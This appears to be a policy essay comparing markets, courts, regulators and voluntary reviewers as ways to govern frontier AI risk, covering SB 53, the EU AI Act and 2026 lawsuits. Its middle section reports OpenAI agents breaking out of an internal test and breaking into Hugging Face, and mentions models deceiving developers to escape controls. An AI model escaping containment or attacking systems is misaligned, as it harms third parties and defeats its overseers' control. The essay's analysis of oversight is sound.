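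Some of his safeguards would work less well today. Developers would have had to give the agency their source code, but a modern model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numerical values set during training, which are not in the source code. He also relied on limits to the president's power to dismiss agency leaders, most of which the Supreme Court removed in 2026. The most serious problem is that he would have exempted developers from strict liability when they tested systems in closed environments under the agency's rules. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a supposedly closed test and attacked another company.

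Five conditions now matter most to the choice of institution:

- **Few developers.** A regulator can study each one closely, but the developers can also organise easily against a rule they dislike.
- **Private knowledge.** Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders may not know what those models can do.
- **Fast change.** *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.
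- **Harm spread over many people.** Most potential victims have too little at stake beforehand to learn about the risk.
- **Effects across borders.** Some victims will live in countries with no authority over the developer.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union relies most on a regulator. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start fining developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Courts will gain a larger role from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to apply a new product liability directive. The directive treats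 software as a product, so a person injured by defective software will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

California gives developers more discretion. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law prescribes no particular standard for it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. They must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law firm O'Melveny says the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

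SB 53 therefore lets the developer choose precautions, gives information to a public office and lets a court impose the penalty. *Trust but Verify* supports this division because developers have most of the expertise and their disclosures can inform later laws. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In one such case, reported in Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing.

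The penalty is also small. In the earlier example, a regulator who caught half of all violations would need a $1 billion fine to make a developer take a $500 million precaution. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits can also deter violations, but the fine alone will rarely change an expensive decision.

New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and lacks California's whistleblower protection, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It does not give a regulator the power to approve models before release.

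The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). They disagree most over pre-emption, the use of federal law to displace state law. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to pre-empt state AI laws through a defence bill (California Attorney General, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*), and Congress left the plan out.

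The main proposals since then assign the work differently. The June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

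Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would displace state rules only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that nothing in it ties the pre-emption to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, the states would still be unable to enforce their own. A bill meant to move these decisions from the states to the federal government could then leave them with the developers. Democrats, many of whom want to regulate AI, take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

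### Three problems

The goal in this comparison is to keep total losses as low as possible. The total includes harm, precautions, the cost of running the institution and the benefits people lose when a useful model is delayed. The four candidates are:

- **Markets:** customers, investors and insurers who can refuse to deal with a developer.
- **Courts:** lawsuits by victims or public officials under existing law.
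- **A regulator:** a public agency that can demand tests and incident reports, inspect models in internal use and delay a release. No American agency has all these powers, but a legislature could create one.
- **Voluntary bodies:** outside reviewers whom a developer invites to examine its models.

Six questions apply to each candidate. Can it find out what it needs to know (information)? Can the people who may be harmed make themselves heard (participation)? Does it still work if the harm exceeds what the developer can pay (payment)? Can the developer ignore, stop or sway it (pressure)? Does it act in time (speed)? Can anyone correct its mistakes (reversibility)?

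The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. The ranking is a further judgement rather than a sum of the ratings, because a weakness that is tolerable for one problem can rule out an arrangement for another.

| Problem | Institution | Information | Participation | Payment | Pressure | Speed | Reversibility | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot injures a user | Markets | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | 3 |
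| | Courts | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | 1 |
| | Regulator | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | 2 |
| | Voluntary bodies | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Good | 4 |
| Released model contributes to a catastrophe | Markets | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | 4 |
| | Courts | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | 3 |
| | Regulator | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | 1 |
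| | Voluntary bodies | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | 2 |
| Model causes harm during internal testing or use | Markets | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | 4 |
| | Courts | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | 2 |
| | Regulator | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | 1 |
| | Voluntary bodies | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Good | Fair | 3 |

Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. His family has enough at stake to sue, the court can order the developer to hand over the conversations and its safety tests, and the developer can easily afford to pay damages. A judgment may take years, leaving other users at risk in the meantime, but each new case gives the developer another reason to fix the problem. Customers can leave before a court rules, but few parents can tell how a chatbot will behave after months of conversation. Courts are therefore the best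 choice in this case, with a regulator a close second. A regulator would do better than courts if the chatbot did a little harm to each of a million people.

The order reverses when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose criminals use a released model to shut down hospitals in several countries. Most victims have never dealt with the developer, and the damage may exceed everything it owns. A regulator can act before release. If it wrongly delays a safe model, it can lift the delay, but it can't undo a wrong approval. Outside reviewers may understand the model better than officials do, but the developer can release it whatever the reviewers find. The best arrangement probably combines reviewers' expertise with a regulator's power to stop the release, and keeps liability for harm the regulator misses.

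When a model causes harm while it is used only inside the company that developed it, customers cannot judge it because they have never used it. The victim may not know who is responsible. A victim that finds out may be a company with enough at stake to sue, and the harm may be small enough for the developer to pay for. Courts therefore rank ahead of voluntary bodies in this case, though not for a catastrophe. The regulator ranks first only because the one considered here can inspect unreleased models. If it had to rely on a narrow duty to report incidents, it would fall to third.

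### How the predictions compare with events

All the events below happened before anyone filled in the table, so the table's agreement with them is only weak evidence for it. A mismatch would be more informative.

The injury lawsuits fit the first part of the table. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). By mid-November at least eight states were suing the company over harm from ChatGPT (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it. The lawsuits, press coverage and worried customers may all have encouraged those protections, so nobody can credit the courts alone.

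Scherer anticipated two features of these cases. He warned in 2016 that courts would have to decide whether AI was a product or a service, because the answer may determine whether strict liability applies. Florida's product liability claims raise that question. He also expected lawsuits to concentrate on the most visible systems, and chatbots used by children are more visible than models inside a laboratory.

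State lawsuits also help people whose losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 users as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. A developer could face a much larger penalty under an ordinary consumer law than under California's law on catastrophic AI risk.

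#### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken in during an internal test. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

California's new reporting law did not help, because the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, as an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The laws in California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to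 escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials may need a report before they can tell whether an incident meets all the conditions of this fourth kind.

Lobbying may partly explain why the law is so narrow. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of frontier developers. OpenAI and eight of California's members of Congress had opposed it. SB 53, its replacement, dropped the audits, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened it further after lobbying by the technology industry. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but yearly audits would at least have given outsiders a regular look at developers' safety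 practices.

Voluntary review produced more information than the state did. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a critical report in late August. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The review fits the table's combination of good information and poor resistance to pressure.

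State officials had much less information. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said the company had "released" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI had reported an accident during internal testing. The difference matters because a rule about releases would not have applied to such an accident.

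In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have learned from the accident or preferred new rules for everyone to a lawsuit against itself. Either way, publicity changed what a powerful company asked for, as Komesar's account of disasters and politics would predict.

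The incident exposes a weakness in the table. The table ranks the regulator first for internal harm by assuming it has an ideal inspection power, but the political process that would have to create such a regulator had recently produced SB 53 instead. Comparing an ideal regulator with real courts and real reviewers comes close to the nirvana fallacy. If the regulator were rated under SB 53 as it stood in July, the ranking would be courts first, then voluntary bodies, the regulator and markets.

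#### Two lawsuits from November

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public in general. He is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

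The attorney general is using a court to do some of a regulator's work. The lawsuit may uncover what METR and Redwood agreed not to examine, because a court can order OpenAI to produce its records. It is also slow, since the state filed almost four months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem. That doesn't excuse its conduct if the allegations are true, but it counts in favor of a regulator, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, while a regulator could set one rule for all developers.

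Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups want a court to bar these companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Their claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). When the Bot Mutiny article was published, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

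*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has mostly encouraged developers to police themselves and that Congress has not regulated them. The groups therefore have a good reason to try a court, where a judge must at least consider their complaint. But how capable an AI system may safely become is a general policy question, the kind Scherer thought courts handled worst. The law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which fits a consumer who bought a faulty product much better than a person who fears a future disaster.

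Bargaining also could not correct an overly strict injunction here, as it could in principle have done in the Atlantic Cement case, where the company could have paid seven landowners to accept its dust. The four nonprofits cannot be paid to accept a catastrophe on behalf of everyone else. The judge would therefore have to revise the order as the technology changed, in effect doing a regulator's work without a regulator's staff. The suit could still succeed in part if it persuades legislators to act or makes the companies disclose more.

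### What would change the rankings

For chatbot injuries, the regulator would become a better choice than courts if judges ruled that a chatbot's words were protected speech, or if most injuries turned out to be small and hard to trace. Evidence that parents can and do compare chatbots' safety records would favour markets.

Courts would become more useful for preventing catastrophes if smaller accidents usually came first, as Weil's punitive damages require. A regulator's approval might be worse than none if the regulator could not hire people who understand frontier models, or if developers could have its leaders dismissed. Independent reviewers with a legal right of access would then be the better choice.

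For internal harm, the most important fact is who can see unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena recommend reporting unexpected behaviour before it does harm and giving officials the power to investigate. They also point out that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about internal use. A state office adds little if it receives a warning about national security but cannot share it. If powerful models were widely published, anyone could test them privately, and a regulator would have far more than ten companies to watch.

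### How much the risk estimate decides

A critic could say that all this comparison is a sideshow, because the choice really depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a licensing agency would cost $12 billion a year, mostly in delayed benefits, and would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by half. It is worth having if

p × e × H > K,

where p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the agency, e is the share of that risk the agency removes, H is the harm and K is the agency's cost. With these figures, p must exceed 2.4%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% a year should support the agency, and someone who puts it at 0.2% should oppose it, even if they agree on everything about how agencies behave.

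Institutional evidence moves the threshold, but perhaps not by much. If the agency removed a quarter of the risk instead of half, p would have to exceed 4.8%. Careful study might settle a disagreement of that size, but the estimates of p in this example differ by a factor of 25, and no study of existing institutions can show which is right.

The criticism is largely correct for expensive arrangements whose main benefit is preventing a catastrophe, but it is much weaker elsewhere. The ranking for chatbot injuries does not depend on p. When two arrangements cost the same, the one that removes more risk is better whatever the value of p. Cheap measures also pass the test at low values of p. If incident reports cost $5 million a year and removed only 1% of the risk, they would be worthwhile whenever p exceeded 0.05%. The person who rejects the agency when p is 0.2% should still want the reports,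 which might give both sides a reason to change their estimates of p.

### National institutions and a global risk

The four candidates operate within one country or, in the EU's case, one group of countries, but a catastrophe might cross those borders. Suppose 70% of the worldwide risk comes from developers the agency can control. Halving their share removes 35% of the total, and the threshold rises from 2.4% to about 3.4%. If work moving abroad brings back 20 percentage points of the risk, the net reduction is only 15% and the threshold is 8%. A legislature that ignored harm to foreigners would set the threshold higher still, and those foreigners could not vote it out of office.

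Scherer considered this objection and chose national law because a comprehensive treaty seemed unlikely. He thought a treaty might become possible if countries had already built their own regulatory systems, or if they strongly agreed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. Wiener raises a current version of the objection, noting that anyone can download many capable models and that many of them come from overseas.

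National rules can still reach beyond a country's borders. The EU's law applies to foreign developers who want European customers, and a California court could affect several of the world's leading developers. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes this approach as an alternative to creating new global bodies. The approach works as long as foreign developers want access to the market, but it does little about a developer that publishes its model for free from elsewhere or a government that uses a model in secret.

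The review also sorts 49 proposals for new global bodies into seven models, ranging from scientific panels to organisations that enforce limits. An analyst could compare these models using the same six questions. Enforcement would be difficult, since a powerful state can refuse to join or keep inspectors out. A scientific panel is easier to create, but critics quoted in the review point out that researchers often cannot get the data they need about digital technologies. The panel would depend on what developers disclosed, and only national and regional governments can currently compel disclosure.
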